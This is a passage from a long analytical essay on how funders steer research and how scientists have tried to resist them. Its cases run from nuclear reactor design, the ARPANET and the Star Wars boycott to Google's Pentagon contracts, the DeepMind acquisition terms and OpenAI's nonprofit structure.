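The French switch fits both the view that light water was simply better and Cowan's theory. France's state electricity company wanted light water because it expected cheaper power, even though the country's own atomic energy agency had developed the gas-cooled design. Cowan's theory predicts the same decision, because by 1969 American manufacturers had years of experience with light water.

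Weinberg himself preferred a *molten-salt reactor* for power stations, in which the fuel is dissolved in hot liquid salt. He wanted it to be a *breeder*, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, because he expected uranium to run short. It would have turned thorium, a more plentiful metal, into fuel.

This design also began with a military patron. The Air Force spent more than $1 billion between 1946 and 1961 trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber. *Alvin M. Weinberg* (Wadsworth 2008) reports that Weinberg cheerfully admitted the idea was thoroughly impractical. The project still gave his laboratory at Oak Ridge three reactors and helped it get its first particle accelerators and digital computers. The bomber never flew, but the scientists got several years of research on molten salt that they later used in their own work. This is a fair example of scientists using the military's money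 for their own ends, which Forman thought physicists only imagined they were doing.

*Molten salt reactors were trouble in the 1960s* (Ramana, 2022) describes repeated problems with the small molten-salt reactor that Oak Ridge ran from 1965 to 1969, which enthusiasts still cite as proof that the design worked. Its designers planned for 10 megawatts of heat, but it never produced more than 8. It ran about 40 per cent of the time, and only 58 of its 225 shutdowns were planned. The alloy that Oak Ridge had developed to resist the salt became brittle and cracked. The Atomic Energy Commission gave these and other technical reasons for ending the programme, including swelling graphite and the difficulty of containing radioactive tritium gas.

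Ramana compares the reactor's running time with the 90 per cent or more that commercial stations achieve today, which is an unfair comparison for an experimental reactor. The cracking is a more serious objection, because it came from the chemistry of the design rather than from inexperience. Scientists at the Idaho National Laboratory reviewed the available materials in 2018 and could only recommend a systematic programme to develop better ones. Nobody can be sure whether more money in the 1970s would have solved the problem.

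The Union of Concerned Scientists (2021) also judges that molten-salt, gas-cooled and sodium-cooled reactors are less mature than light-water reactors and pose additional safety and security risks. The difference in maturity does not help settle the argument, because a design that lost its funding fifty years ago would be immature even if it were better.

By then the Commission favoured another design, a breeder cooled by liquid sodium. Milton Shaw, who had led the Shippingport team under Rickover, became head of the Commission's reactor development in 1964. From about 1968 he put nearly all its resources into the sodium breeder, ended work on other designs, and cut back safety research at the national laboratories. Rofer, who worked in a reactor division at Los Alamos that closed as a result, says Shaw barely consulted the laboratories' senior staff.

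Weinberg objected, particularly about safety. Congressman Chet Holifield, who chaired the committee on atomic energy, told him it might be time to leave the field. In 1972 Union Carbide, which ran Oak Ridge for the Commission, told Weinberg it was dismissing him, and he formally resigned in December 1973. In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's 1995 interview, *A visit with Alvin Weinberg*, he said he had favoured molten salt for its safety and had not believed in the sodium breeder. He said Holifield was also angry about a plan to turn Oak Ridge into a national environmental laboratory.

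The dispute that led to Weinberg's removal was about which breeder reactor should come next. Electricity companies had already been ordering light-water reactors for about ten years, so his dismissal explains very little about why light water prevailed, though it is sometimes told as the story of how light water beat a safer rival. It is good evidence that a funder could get rid of a prominent scientist who disagreed with it.

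The funder did not get what it wanted either. Shaw's money was enough to stop work on other reactors, but his programme never built its planned sodium breeder prototype at Clinch River, Tennessee. The project cost more than expected, people worried that plutonium fuel would help to spread nuclear weapons, and prospectors found more uranium. The Commission had also forecast that the United States would have 1,100 gigawatts of nuclear power in 2000, about eleven times the most it has ever had. With so much less nuclear power than forecast, the country had much less need for any kind of breeder, including Weinberg's.

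With a different first buyer, American power stations might well have used gas-cooled or heavy-water reactors, since both designs worked elsewhere. They would have been much less likely to use molten-salt reactors.

### The ARPANET and the commercial internet

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, which had paid for TRG's work on the laser, was much less specific about what it wanted from computer networks than the Navy was about reactors. In 1966 Robert Taylor, who ran the agency's computing office, had a separate terminal for each of three distant computers, which could not communicate with one another. The agency's director, Charles Herzfeld, gave him about a million dollars to connect its researchers' computers. The resulting network, the ARPANET, began operating in 1969 at four sites in California and Utah.

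The network's designers wanted to let researchers share one another's computers, programs and data. Lawrence Roberts, who led the project, explained this in a 1967 paper, before the network existed. The agency's aim is harder to establish. Herzfeld later denied that it had built the network to survive a nuclear war. But Stephen Lukasik, who directed the agency in the early 1970s, wrote in 2011 that he had funded the network largely to improve military command and control, including control of nuclear forces. Both accounts are retrospective, and each man may be right about his own motives.

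The agency left most technical decisions to the researchers. Graduate students wrote many of the early rules for exchanging data and circulated them as "requests for comments", which anyone on the network could answer. By 1973 electronic mail, which had hardly featured in the original plans, made up most of the traffic. The military got what it wanted without stopping any of this. In 1983 it moved its operational users to a separate network, while the researchers stayed on the existing one.

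The ARPANET's main technique, *packet switching*, did not depend on ARPA's funding. It divides a message into small blocks that can travel separately. Paul Baran worked out a version at RAND in the early 1960s, with Air Force money, for a telephone network that could survive a nuclear attack. Donald Davies, at a British government laboratory, arrived at the same idea independently in 1965 because he wanted people to be able to use distant computers interactively. Someone would very probably have built a packet-switched network without ARPA.

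It is less certain that the network would have been open to everyone. Nextgov recounts that the French introduced a national network called Minitel in the early 1980s and gave many homes free terminals. Before 1990, it offered banking, shopping and train tickets to millions of people. The American companies CompuServe and America Online also signed up millions of subscribers to closed services. Klee Dienes, a software entrepreneur whom Nextgov interviewed, attributes the difference to who paid. He says private investors ask what will keep competitors out, while governments want systems that work together.

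Minitel is a problem for this explanation because the French state paid for it too. The state telephone company controlled the central system through which other businesses offered their services, whereas on the internet people could add a new service without asking whoever ran the network. The American agency's willingness to leave researchers alone therefore seems to have mattered more than its use of public money.

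Commercial money arrived in the 1990s. The National Science Foundation had been running the main long-distance links for American universities, and its rules excluded most commercial traffic. It relaxed those rules early in the decade and handed the traffic over to private carriers in 1995. The companies kept the researchers' communication protocols because a firm that used different ones would have cut itself off from everyone else, so in this case lock-in preserved the designers' work.

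Companies had much more influence on what people used the network for. In 1994 an engineer at Netscape, which made an early web browser, introduced the *cookie*, a small file that lets a website recognise a returning visitor. Online shops needed it to remember what a customer had put in a basket, but advertisers were soon using cookies to follow people from site to site. Roberts's plan to share scarce computers had nothing to do with advertising. The researchers' design survived the change of funder, but they had no right to control how it was used.

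### Measuring the effect of money

Case histories like these depend on judging what would have happened otherwise. Economists have tried to measure the effect of funding across many projects at once, but the direction of research is easier to measure than the intentions behind it.

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers asked how much money it takes to get scientists to change subjects. The National Institutes of Health usually let scientists propose their own topics, but sometimes set money aside for a topic the agency has chosen. Myers compared the descriptions of the agency's topics with scientists' earlier publications and looked at who applied when different amounts were offered. He found that getting scientists to move even slightly away from their existing work took a great deal of money.

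This gives some idea of the burden *z* in Aghion and colleagues' model, the extra pay that a directed scientist asks for. But a biologist may avoid a new topic because it is dull, because it seems wrong, or because learning it would take three years, and applications look the same in each case. The result also suggests that patrons will usually find it cheaper to pay scientists who already work on related topics than to get others to switch, so a field can change direction without many scientists changing their minds.

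Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied a much larger intervention in *America, Jump-Started* (2023). During the Second World War, Vannevar Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development gave research contracts to universities and companies. Gross and Sampat compared places and technologies that received many contracts with those that received few. The heavily funded ones produced more patents until at least the 1970s, and American invention as a whole shifted towards the fields the office had funded.

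Bush's office tended to choose places that were already strong, such as MIT, and those places might have grown anyway. Gross and Sampat could look at patenting before the war, which reduces this problem but does not entirely remove it. If they are right, the office had a large effect that it was not seeking, since it signed radar contracts to help win the war and not to build an electronics industry in Boston.

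*The Science Before the War*, in The New Atlantis, argues that wartime funding gets too much credit, because radar, the computer and the atomic bomb all rested on older research that had no practical goal. Radar, for example, depended on nineteenth-century work on electromagnetic waves. Its most important wartime component was the cavity magnetron, a compact source of powerful short radio waves. Two physicists in Birmingham invented it in 1939, but American researchers had independently invented a similar device, and Japan, Germany and Russia had less successful versions.

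Many inventors in many countries developed the magnetron, which suggests that no single patron was essential to it. But the Birmingham physicists were working under contract to the British Admiralty, so their research was hardly undirected. The United States then spent $1.5 billion developing radar at MIT, three-quarters of what it spent on the atomic bomb, in a laboratory that employed almost four thousand people. Older science made radar possible, but wartime money largely explains how quickly it became a working system and probably why so much of the later industry grew up where it did.

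The universities of Manchester and Cambridge both had working computers by 1949, so the historian Matthew Hersch overstates the American government's role when he tells Nextgov that the digital electronic computer would not exist without its support. But both universities had learned from American designs that the US Army had paid for.

Iori, Martinelli and Mina (2021), in *The direction of technical change in AI*, examined 114,670 AI patents that the United States granted between 1976 and 2019. Government bodies owned 929 of them, including 370 owned by the Navy. Some of the government-owned patents were also among the 3,597 that acknowledged government funding, and the Department of Defense had supported nearly half of those 3,597.

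Iori and colleagues wanted to know which patents had most influenced the direction of the field. Citation counts alone can miss patents whose influence comes through a long chain of later inventions. Two 1980s patents, one from IBM and one from Bell Laboratories, introduced a statistical method that became a foundation of speech recognition, but each had fewer than 200 citations after thirty years. The researchers therefore linked every patent to those it cited and counted how many paths from the oldest inventions to the newest passed through each one. If three paths lead to a patent and four lead onwards from it, it lies on 3 × 4 = 12 paths.

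On this measure, patents with government backing scored 224 per cent higher than others, after allowing for their subject, position in the network and several other characteristics. Most of the difference came from the government's own patents, which scored about seven times as high as patents without government backing. Contractors' patents scored 57 per cent higher. The advantage was greatest early in the field's development and shrank as companies took over. By the paper's estimates, it would disappear about thirty steps along the citation chain.

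Officials may have chosen subjects that were already about to become important. Iori and colleagues tested for this by comparing each government-backed patent with another from the same technical class and stage of development, and the gap became somewhat larger. They also used changes in defence patenting to isolate the effect of government money, on the grounds that the military spends for geopolitical reasons. The size of that estimate is not believable, because it implies that government funding multiplies a patent's paths by nearly 10²⁰, a factor larger than the number of paths in the whole network. The simpler comparisons are more credible, but they cannot rule out that officials were good at picking the best project within a class.

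The data cover an earlier period of AI, when speech recognition had the densest network of patents, and they leave out methods that researchers published without patenting. Within those limits, they are fairly good evidence that government-backed inventions had an unusually large influence on later work.

Patent studies can link a technology to government funding, but they are much weaker evidence that the government got what it wanted. In 2004 and 2005, for example, the Pentagon's research agency held races for driverless vehicles, when Congress wanted a third of the military's ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. A Stanford team won the 2005 race, and Google later hired its members to start the project that became Waymo. A patent study might correctly trace the technology back to military money, but the best-known result is a taxi service, and the military missed its target.

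## Does it change anything when scientists refuse to do the work?

The engineers who won the Pentagon's race for driverless vehicles later joined Google. Scientists who object to a funder's plans can go further and refuse the work from the start. The effect of refusing depends first on how easily the funder can replace them.

### A model of refusal

Suppose a share *s* of the people qualified for a project refuse to work on it, and the patron can replace a share *r* of those who refuse. The share of the work lost is *s*(1 − *r*). If 30 per cent refuse, the patron loses 6 per cent of the work if it can replace 80 per cent of them, and 27 per cent if it can replace only 10 per cent.

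The two shares are connected, because each scientist who refuses leaves one fewer possible replacement for the others. A patron can replace a tenth of a profession much more easily than nine-tenths of it. Nearly everyone who could have done the experiments observed the biologists' halt of 1974, which helps explain why it held.

The model also counts everyone's work as equally valuable. Suppose instead that ten leading researchers produce 20 per cent of a project's value and 1,000 other staff produce the rest. If all ten leaders quit and the patron can replace a tenth of their work, the project loses 18 per cent of its value. If 100 of the others quit and the patron can replace nine-tenths of their work, it loses 0.8 per cent.

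Refusal can also affect people outside the project. If publicity about the refusal leads lawmakers to cut the budget by 10 per cent, a project that has already lost 6 per cent of its work keeps about 85 per cent (0.94 × 0.90), and most of the loss comes from the cut. Publicity may put students off the field, though the patron might not notice for years, or it may attract recruits who like the project. A patron may also give in to a threat to resign before anyone leaves, so a count of resignations can understate what a protest achieved.

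### The boycott of missile-defence money

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Critics called the resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, "Star Wars". In June 1985 two physicists, Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright, began circulating a pledge at Cornell University not to seek or accept money from the programme. According to Physics Today, the petition's premise was that the programme and its political acceptance depended crucially on scientists taking part. The text published by the American Physical Society focuses more on political acceptance. The signatories feared that famous universities would make the programme look respectable, and they hoped to persuade the public and Congress not to support it.

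Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by 13 May 1986, including majorities in 59 physics departments. John Kogut, an organiser at the University of Illinois, said that 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top twenty physics departments had signed. In *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, he later put the total at nearly 7,000.

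In the model's terms, *s* was very high among leading academic physicists, but so was *r*. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* (1986) quotes a spokesman for the missile-defence office, who said that researchers had sent in 3,000 unsolicited basic-research proposals in early 1986 and that the office could fund only a tenth of them. If 57 per cent of those applicants had withdrawn, nearly 1,300 proposals would still have competed for about 300 grants. Officials had an interest in playing down the boycott, but Gronlund also conceded that many people were still willing to do the work. The office may have had to accept weaker physicists, which a count of proposals would not show.

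University physicists were also a small part of the programme. One of its officials told Physics Today that very little of its research was basic. Staff at industrial and national laboratories usually had little control over who funded them, so for some, signing a pledge would have been close to offering to resign. Opponents in those laboratories drafted a letter to Congress instead.

The boycott also went further than many opponents of the programme wanted. In a telephone survey of 549 randomly chosen physicists, 62 per cent opposed deploying the system and 23 per cent supported it, but 77 per cent favoured basic laboratory research on it. Refusing could also put a scientist's funding at risk. Donald Hicks, an undersecretary of defence, told senators that he did not much want the department's money to go to outspoken opponents of its aims, even for basic research.

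### Did the physicists persuade Congress?

The pledge could still have worked by changing votes. The table shows the Defense Department's part of the budget in billions of dollars, taken from the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16*. An American fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | President's request | Approved by Congress | Cut |
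|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 22% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 24% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 33% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 31% |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 18% |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 13% |

Spending nearly tripled in five years, so the boycott did not stop the programme's growth. Congress had cut the programme's budget request before the pledge existed, but it cut more deeply for 1987, the first budget it settled after the organisers announced their total. If the pledge caused all of the extra cut, it cost the programme about $430 million that year, a far bigger loss than the physicists' absence could have caused.

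The pledge probably caused only part of the difference. The Los Angeles Times' *Program's Foes Seek to Cut 1986 Appropriation* (1985) shows that critics in Congress already had a simpler argument, which was that the government was running a large deficit and the programme had spent only 2.5 per cent of its money five months into the fiscal year. The Scientist's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast* reports that many members of Congress were also angry that the administration had reinterpreted the treaty limiting missile defences.

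Whatever their reasons, lawmakers kept the programme well below its planned size. *Statement of Robert F. Hale* (Hale, 1987), Congressional Budget Office testimony to a House committee, reports that the administration wanted about $37 billion for the five years from 1988. Congress approved $18.3 billion.

The American Physical Society, the physicists' professional body, tried to inform the debate by studying directed-energy weapons, which would destroy missiles with lasers or particle beams. Its study group included a scientist from an Air Force laboratory. The group's report, *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* (Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, 1987), concluded that even in the best circumstances, scientists would need a decade or more of intensive research before anyone could make an informed decision about whether such weapons would be effective.

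Because the study used secret information, the Pentagon had to clear it before publication. In The Harvard Crimson's *Weinberger's Office Delays SDI Report*, members of the group accused the defence secretary of holding it back while Congress was setting the budget. If they were right, the Pentagon took the study more seriously than the pledge.

Supporters of missile defence attacked the report when it appeared in April 1987. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos found a real mistake, as Physics Today (1987) explains. The first conclusion put the power of existing chemical lasers at more than 200 kilowatts, a hundredth of what a defence would need. The correct figure was over a megawatt, or about a twentieth, which was still far too weak. The missile-defence office had changed the figure while checking the draft for secrets and later relented, but the group corrected only one of the two places where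 it appeared.

The study seems to have had little separate effect on spending. Congress was already cutting the budget while the report awaited clearance, and it cut a slightly smaller share of the request for 1988 than for 1987. The study did not turn the programme away from lasers either. Hale's testimony, a month before publication, showed that money was already moving towards kinetic weapons, which destroy a missile by hitting it. Their share of weapons spending had risen from 38 per cent in 1984 to 46 per cent in 1987. Holmes (1987) pointed out in *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that the study had not examined these weapons. The physicists may have given sceptical lawmakers a respectable reason for cuts they already wanted to make.

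The government had spent over $30 billion on the programme by 1993, according to Congress's audit office (GAO, 1993). In May of that year the defence secretary announced the "end of the Star Wars era" and gave priority to defence against shorter-range missiles. By then the Soviet Union, the main reason for the shield, no longer existed.

### Project Maven

Unlike the physicists, who were refusing grants from a government that did not employ them, Google's staff were trying to influence their own employer, which needed them for many other things. In March 2018 they learned that the company was helping with Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyse drone footage with AI as part of choosing targets. By April about 3,000 had signed an open letter against it (Belfield, 2020, *Activism by the AI Community*), and the total later reached about 4,000. Several people resigned. In June Google announced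 that it would not renew the contract, and in October it withdrew from the competition for a much larger Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

The protesters changed Google's policy but did not end the project. Palantir, a data-analysis company that already worked for armies and intelligence agencies, took over much of the work, and in 2024 the US Army awarded it a contract worth up to $480 million for Maven software. The model therefore applies twice here. To stop the work, the engineers had to be hard for Google to replace, which may have been true in 2018, and Google had to be hard for the Pentagon to replace, which was not.

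Even so, The New York Times reported in March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped the earlier contract and might back out again.

### Google's agreement of 2026

By then the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent about two months trying to keep Google from agreeing. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner explains that he did not expect Google to care if 100 research engineers quit, because AI teams depend on a few people who are hard to replace. He concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had promised in 2018 not to support autonomous weapons.

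Turner collected about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to act. In March, Dean and other Google researchers signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, a rival lab in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. The New York Times reported that the brief added to some officials' doubts about Google, so the brief had some effect on the patron. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and an internal review body. Dean did not take up the suggestion that he lead that body. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, referred the proposal to two senior policy staff, and Turner never received their assessment.

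In late April, more than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the letter eventually gathered about a thousand names, but Google still signed an agreement that allows the Pentagon to use its Gemini AI model on classified networks. The agreement's wording discourages domestic mass surveillance and the use of autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but legal experts consider those limits unenforceable. One said Google must also remove technical safeguards that block lawful uses the government wants.

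Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the armed forces and would continue to. Hassabis argued that the company needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail, and said its principles had not changed. Managers reassured employees that the military would have only "API access", meaning it would send requests to the model. Turner replies that a classified network would probably run Gemini on its own isolated servers, where Google could not see the requests. He is guessing at the arrangement, but Google could hardly monitor secret military work the way it monitors ordinary customers.

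Google also stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, so the company may still turn down work with an obvious military purpose.

### Why the second protest failed

Although Google's workforce had roughly doubled, the second protest was smaller, partly because of how the company had responded to the first. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the agreement because Google had never clearly told them.

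Laura Nolan also thinks layoffs have weakened employees' position, especially as companies hope that AI will replace some engineers. This may well be true of most staff, but it does not apply to the most sought-after researchers. Fortune (2026) reports that in 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to license a start-up's technology, in a deal that also brought two former Google researchers back to the company. One of them, Noam Shazeer, was leaving again by June 2026.

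Other companies were willing to do the work in 2018 too, so Google cannot fully explain the change by pointing out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. The penalty for refusing, however, was new. A company that left Maven gave up a contract, but in 2026 the Pentagon had told its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products after Anthropic refused.

The product was different too. Maven was a separate project, so an engineer could refuse to join it and still do other work for Google. Gemini is a general-purpose model that the company builds for all its customers, and someone who improves it for doctors also improves it for the Pentagon. An engineer who wants to withhold labour from the Pentagon therefore has to stop working on Gemini altogether, and few people will give up a career to object to one customer.

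OpenAI's experience the same year helps to distinguish between these explanations, because it also dealt with the Pentagon and hired from the same labour market. Its agreement led customers to boycott ChatGPT and at least one senior employee to resign. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Google's agreement came later, had weaker restrictions and attracted less attention, and the company made no visible concession. Publicity and pressure from customers seem to have mattered more than the supply of engineers, though OpenAI kept its contract.

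The new penalty and the general-purpose product probably explain most of the difference between 2018 and 2026. Google's managers had also become more willing to do military work, and in 2025 they dropped a published promise not to build AI for weapons. They might have signed even if 4,000 people had objected again.

### Belfield's case for scarce talent

Belfield argued in 2020 that AI researchers had won concessions largely because companies could not easily replace them. He opened with Hassabis's 2019 remark that "researchers individually have a lot of power" because there were too few of them. Specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Estimates of the number of such specialists ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, but the salaries suggested that demand exceeded supply.

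Belfield listed five things that affect employees' bargaining power: the company's products, its dependence on skilled staff, the rules for bargaining, the labour market, and employees' willingness to act together. He thought all but the rules favoured AI researchers. Companies such as Google sold to the public and so had reason to fear bad publicity. Researchers also seemed willing to leave. In a small British survey, 16 per cent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of technology workers in general.

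More students were training in AI, and he thought newcomers might not share the outlook of researchers who had met for years at the same small conferences. He did not know whether demand for researchers would keep up with supply, or whether the community would stay united.

Events have supported some of Belfield's argument. Customers put pressure on OpenAI, and companies still pay very large sums for a few people. But bargaining power is now concentrated in those few, who have less reason to use it on behalf of everyone else. Belfield also counted company mailing lists and chat rooms among the community's resources, but Google was able to close many of them.

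In an appendix, Belfield suggested treating employees, managers and the government as three parties who all had to agree before leading American companies would work widely on autonomous weapons. The 2026 agreement covers much more than such weapons, but it shows that Google's employees had no veto over its military contracts. In his account of bargaining, Belfield also wrote little about the possibility that a government might punish a company for siding with its staff.

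### What a resignation can still do

Turner thinks Dean could have stopped the agreement by threatening to leave. He infers from the lack of a binding concession in the agreement that Dean made no such threat. This reasoning is weak, since an unsuccessful threat would have resulted in the same agreement. If Turner counts every failure as proof that nobody used their leverage, no outcome could show that the leverage was too small.

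Dean did leave Google in August 2026. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive the same day and that other prominent researchers also left. As the title suggests, DeepMind had other problems. Turner added a note to his essay saying that Pichai had tried to keep Dean and that no public information connected the departure with the Pentagon. Google had already signed when Dean left, and leaving at that point gives a researcher much less leverage than threatening to leave beforehand.

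A few people left explicitly because of the agreement. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, resigned in June, saying that management had lost its moral compass. Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*, reports that he called the decision "unavoidable". In mid-July, Turner knew of nobody besides Mayrhofer and himself who had left over the agreement.

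Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, followed in October. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on routing power through electricity grids. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after Google announced the agreement. She also objected to Google's contract with Israel and urged her colleagues in a letter to "stay human". That month, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) cited a BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to. DeepMind has thousands of employees, so it lost little labour, and the agreement remained in force.

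*The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) credits Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic with putting the safety of AI in general "in the spotlight". In October Biddle described a wave of researchers quitting over fears that AI might turn against humanity, though Coxon may not have inspired the others. One person's absence will hardly slow a frontier lab, so Coxon's departure can have a large effect only if it changes what other people do. In mid-September Perrigo was still asking whether companies and governments could agree to act.

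Employees who want to stay have to act together, and Turner describes why this is difficult. If several senior people threaten to quit, the company only has to offer some of them large bonuses, and the rest will begin to doubt one another. A union could help, and Belfield had named the lack of unions as a weakness. In 2025 about 300 of DeepMind's staff in London reportedly tried to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because of military contracts, and they have since tried to win formal recognition. But when British law forces an employer to recognise a union, it requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays. To gain a say over military contracts, the staff would also need Google's written agreement.

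## Do charters, contracts and pledges hold against funders and states?

A written agreement would give DeepMind's staff something to cite, but someone would still have to make Google keep it. Scientists have tried to bind patrons with patents, charters, trusts and terms of sale, usually while the patron still needed their consent. How long such an agreement holds depends largely on who can enforce it and who decides what to do in situations nobody foresaw.

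### Why patrons are hard to bind

A contract is *incomplete* if it leaves some future cases open, as nearly every long contract does. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that ownership matters mainly because of these gaps. Whoever owns an asset holds the *residual control rights*, the power to decide everything the contract leaves open. They focused mostly on investment, because people put less into a venture if they expect a partner to overrule them later, but their reasoning also applies to scientists who sell a laboratory.

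Suppose the scientists' contract forbids the buyer to make weapons. Ten years later the buyer wants to use the laboratory's work to choose targets for someone else's weapons, which the contract does not cover. The new use is worth $50 million to the buyer, and preventing it is worth $80 million to the scientists. If the scientists kept the right to decide, they will turn down any offer the buyer is willing to make. If the buyer has that right, the scientists would have to pay it more than $50 million to stop the new use. In theory they would pay, so the use would be prevented in either case. In practice scientists rarely have $50 million, so the buyer can go ahead.

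Even a clear promise needs an enforcer. Let *g* be what a patron gains by breaking its promise, *L* what it loses if someone enforces the promise, and *e* the chance that someone does. A patron that cares only about its own gain will keep its word when *eL* is at least *g*. If *L* is 200 and *g* is 5, a one-in-forty chance of enforcement is enough. If *g* rises to 50, the chance has to be one in four, and at 500 even certain enforcement will not deter the patron. A promise can therefore fail just because the technology has become valuable, even if everyone was sincere at the start. If the patron can amend the promise alone, *e* is close to zero and only its reputation is at stake.

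### Insulin

Frederick Banting, Charles Best and James Collip, who helped to develop insulin at the University of Toronto, wanted a patent to stop anyone else from getting one. In 1922 they and their colleagues told the university's president that anyone would be free to make the drug, but "no one could secure a profitable monopoly". In January 1923 the three men sold their rights to the university for a dollar each.

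The university licensed manufacturers and checked the quality of what they made, as agreed, so the patent served its inventors' purpose better than Szilard's secret patent served his. But the American patent lasted only seventeen years and covered only the original extract. The inventors had no rights over the products companies later patented, which included longer-acting forms, human insulin made by bacteria, and altered molecules that work faster.

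By the 2010s three companies, Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk and Sanofi, sold nearly all the insulin in the United States. Lilly introduced a fast-acting insulin, Humalog, at $21 a vial in 1996, and by 2019 its list price was about $275. In a survey at a Yale clinic, a quarter of patients said they had used less insulin than their doctors prescribed because of the cost. The companies received less than the list price because they returned much of the money to insurers and their agents as rebates, but patients without good insurance could face the full price.

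Patents alone cannot explain these prices, because the same companies sold similar products in other countries for far less. The RAND Corporation estimated that manufacturers charged an average of $98.70 for a standard unit of insulin in the United States in 2018, before rebates, and $12 in Canada. The main difference was that other governments limited or negotiated drug prices.

American insulin prices fell after Congress voted in 2021 to remove a limit on the rebates that drug companies owe Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. From January 2024, companies that had raised prices steeply could have owed Medicaid more than they charged for the drug. During 2023 all three major insulin makers announced cuts of 70 per cent or more on some of their main products. Public anger and new competitors may have contributed, but the timing suggests that the rebate law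 mattered a great deal. The change in the rebate formula did more for American patients than the inventors' decision, a century earlier, to give up their profits to keep insulin affordable.

### DeepMind's terms and Google's pledge

DeepMind's founders had bargaining power when they sold their company to Google in January 2014, for a reported £400 million. They obtained two main concessions: Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and it would set up an ethics board. The full text of these commitments has never been public. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that a separate agreement gave the ethics board ultimate control over any artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) that DeepMind created.

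Only Google and DeepMind could enforce the terms of their 2014 deal, and Google now owned DeepMind. Google never named the members of the ethics board, which reportedly met only once. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give them more independence. They had little bargaining power because DeepMind was losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year and depended on Google's computers. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, which made it hard to tell which technology the 2014 terms covered.

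In June 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, Google publicly pledged not to build weapons, other technology whose principal purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. Google's own reviewers applied the rules, and outsiders had no right to complain if the reviewers got it wrong.

The pledge also had a large gap, because a general-purpose model has no principal purpose and Google could arguably have sold one to an army without breaking the pledge. In February 2025 the company removed the list of forbidden uses anyway. Demis Hassabis and a colleague said that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Google still promised human oversight and respect for international law, but it no longer ruled out any particular product. Its agreement with the Pentagon followed in 2026. Alex Turner objects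 in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis's assurances amount to building "a world-reshaping technology on personal trust".

### OpenAI's nonprofit

OpenAI's founders tried to avoid having an owner. In December 2015 they set it up as a nonprofit that would work for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and OpenAI would judge whether a rival met that test.

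OpenAI's nonprofit could not raise enough money for the computers it needed, so in 2019 it created a company that could take investment. Investors' returns were initially capped at a hundred times what they put in. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and owed investors nothing, and OpenAI advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation. Microsoft eventually committed about $13 billion without getting a seat on the board.

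The board used its power on 17 November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

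The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they gave way because the staff and Microsoft, the main investor, could have rebuilt the company elsewhere and left the board with little to control. Nearly all the employees used their considerable leverage that week on the same side as Microsoft. The scientists were not a separate party. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, voted to dismiss Altman and then signed the letter demanding his return.

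State officials were harder to get round. American charities have to use their assets for their stated purpose, and state attorneys general can take them to court if they do not. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would give up control of the company. The following May it dropped that part of the plan after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under the version they accepted in October 2025:

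- the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft about 27 per cent;
- the foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them;
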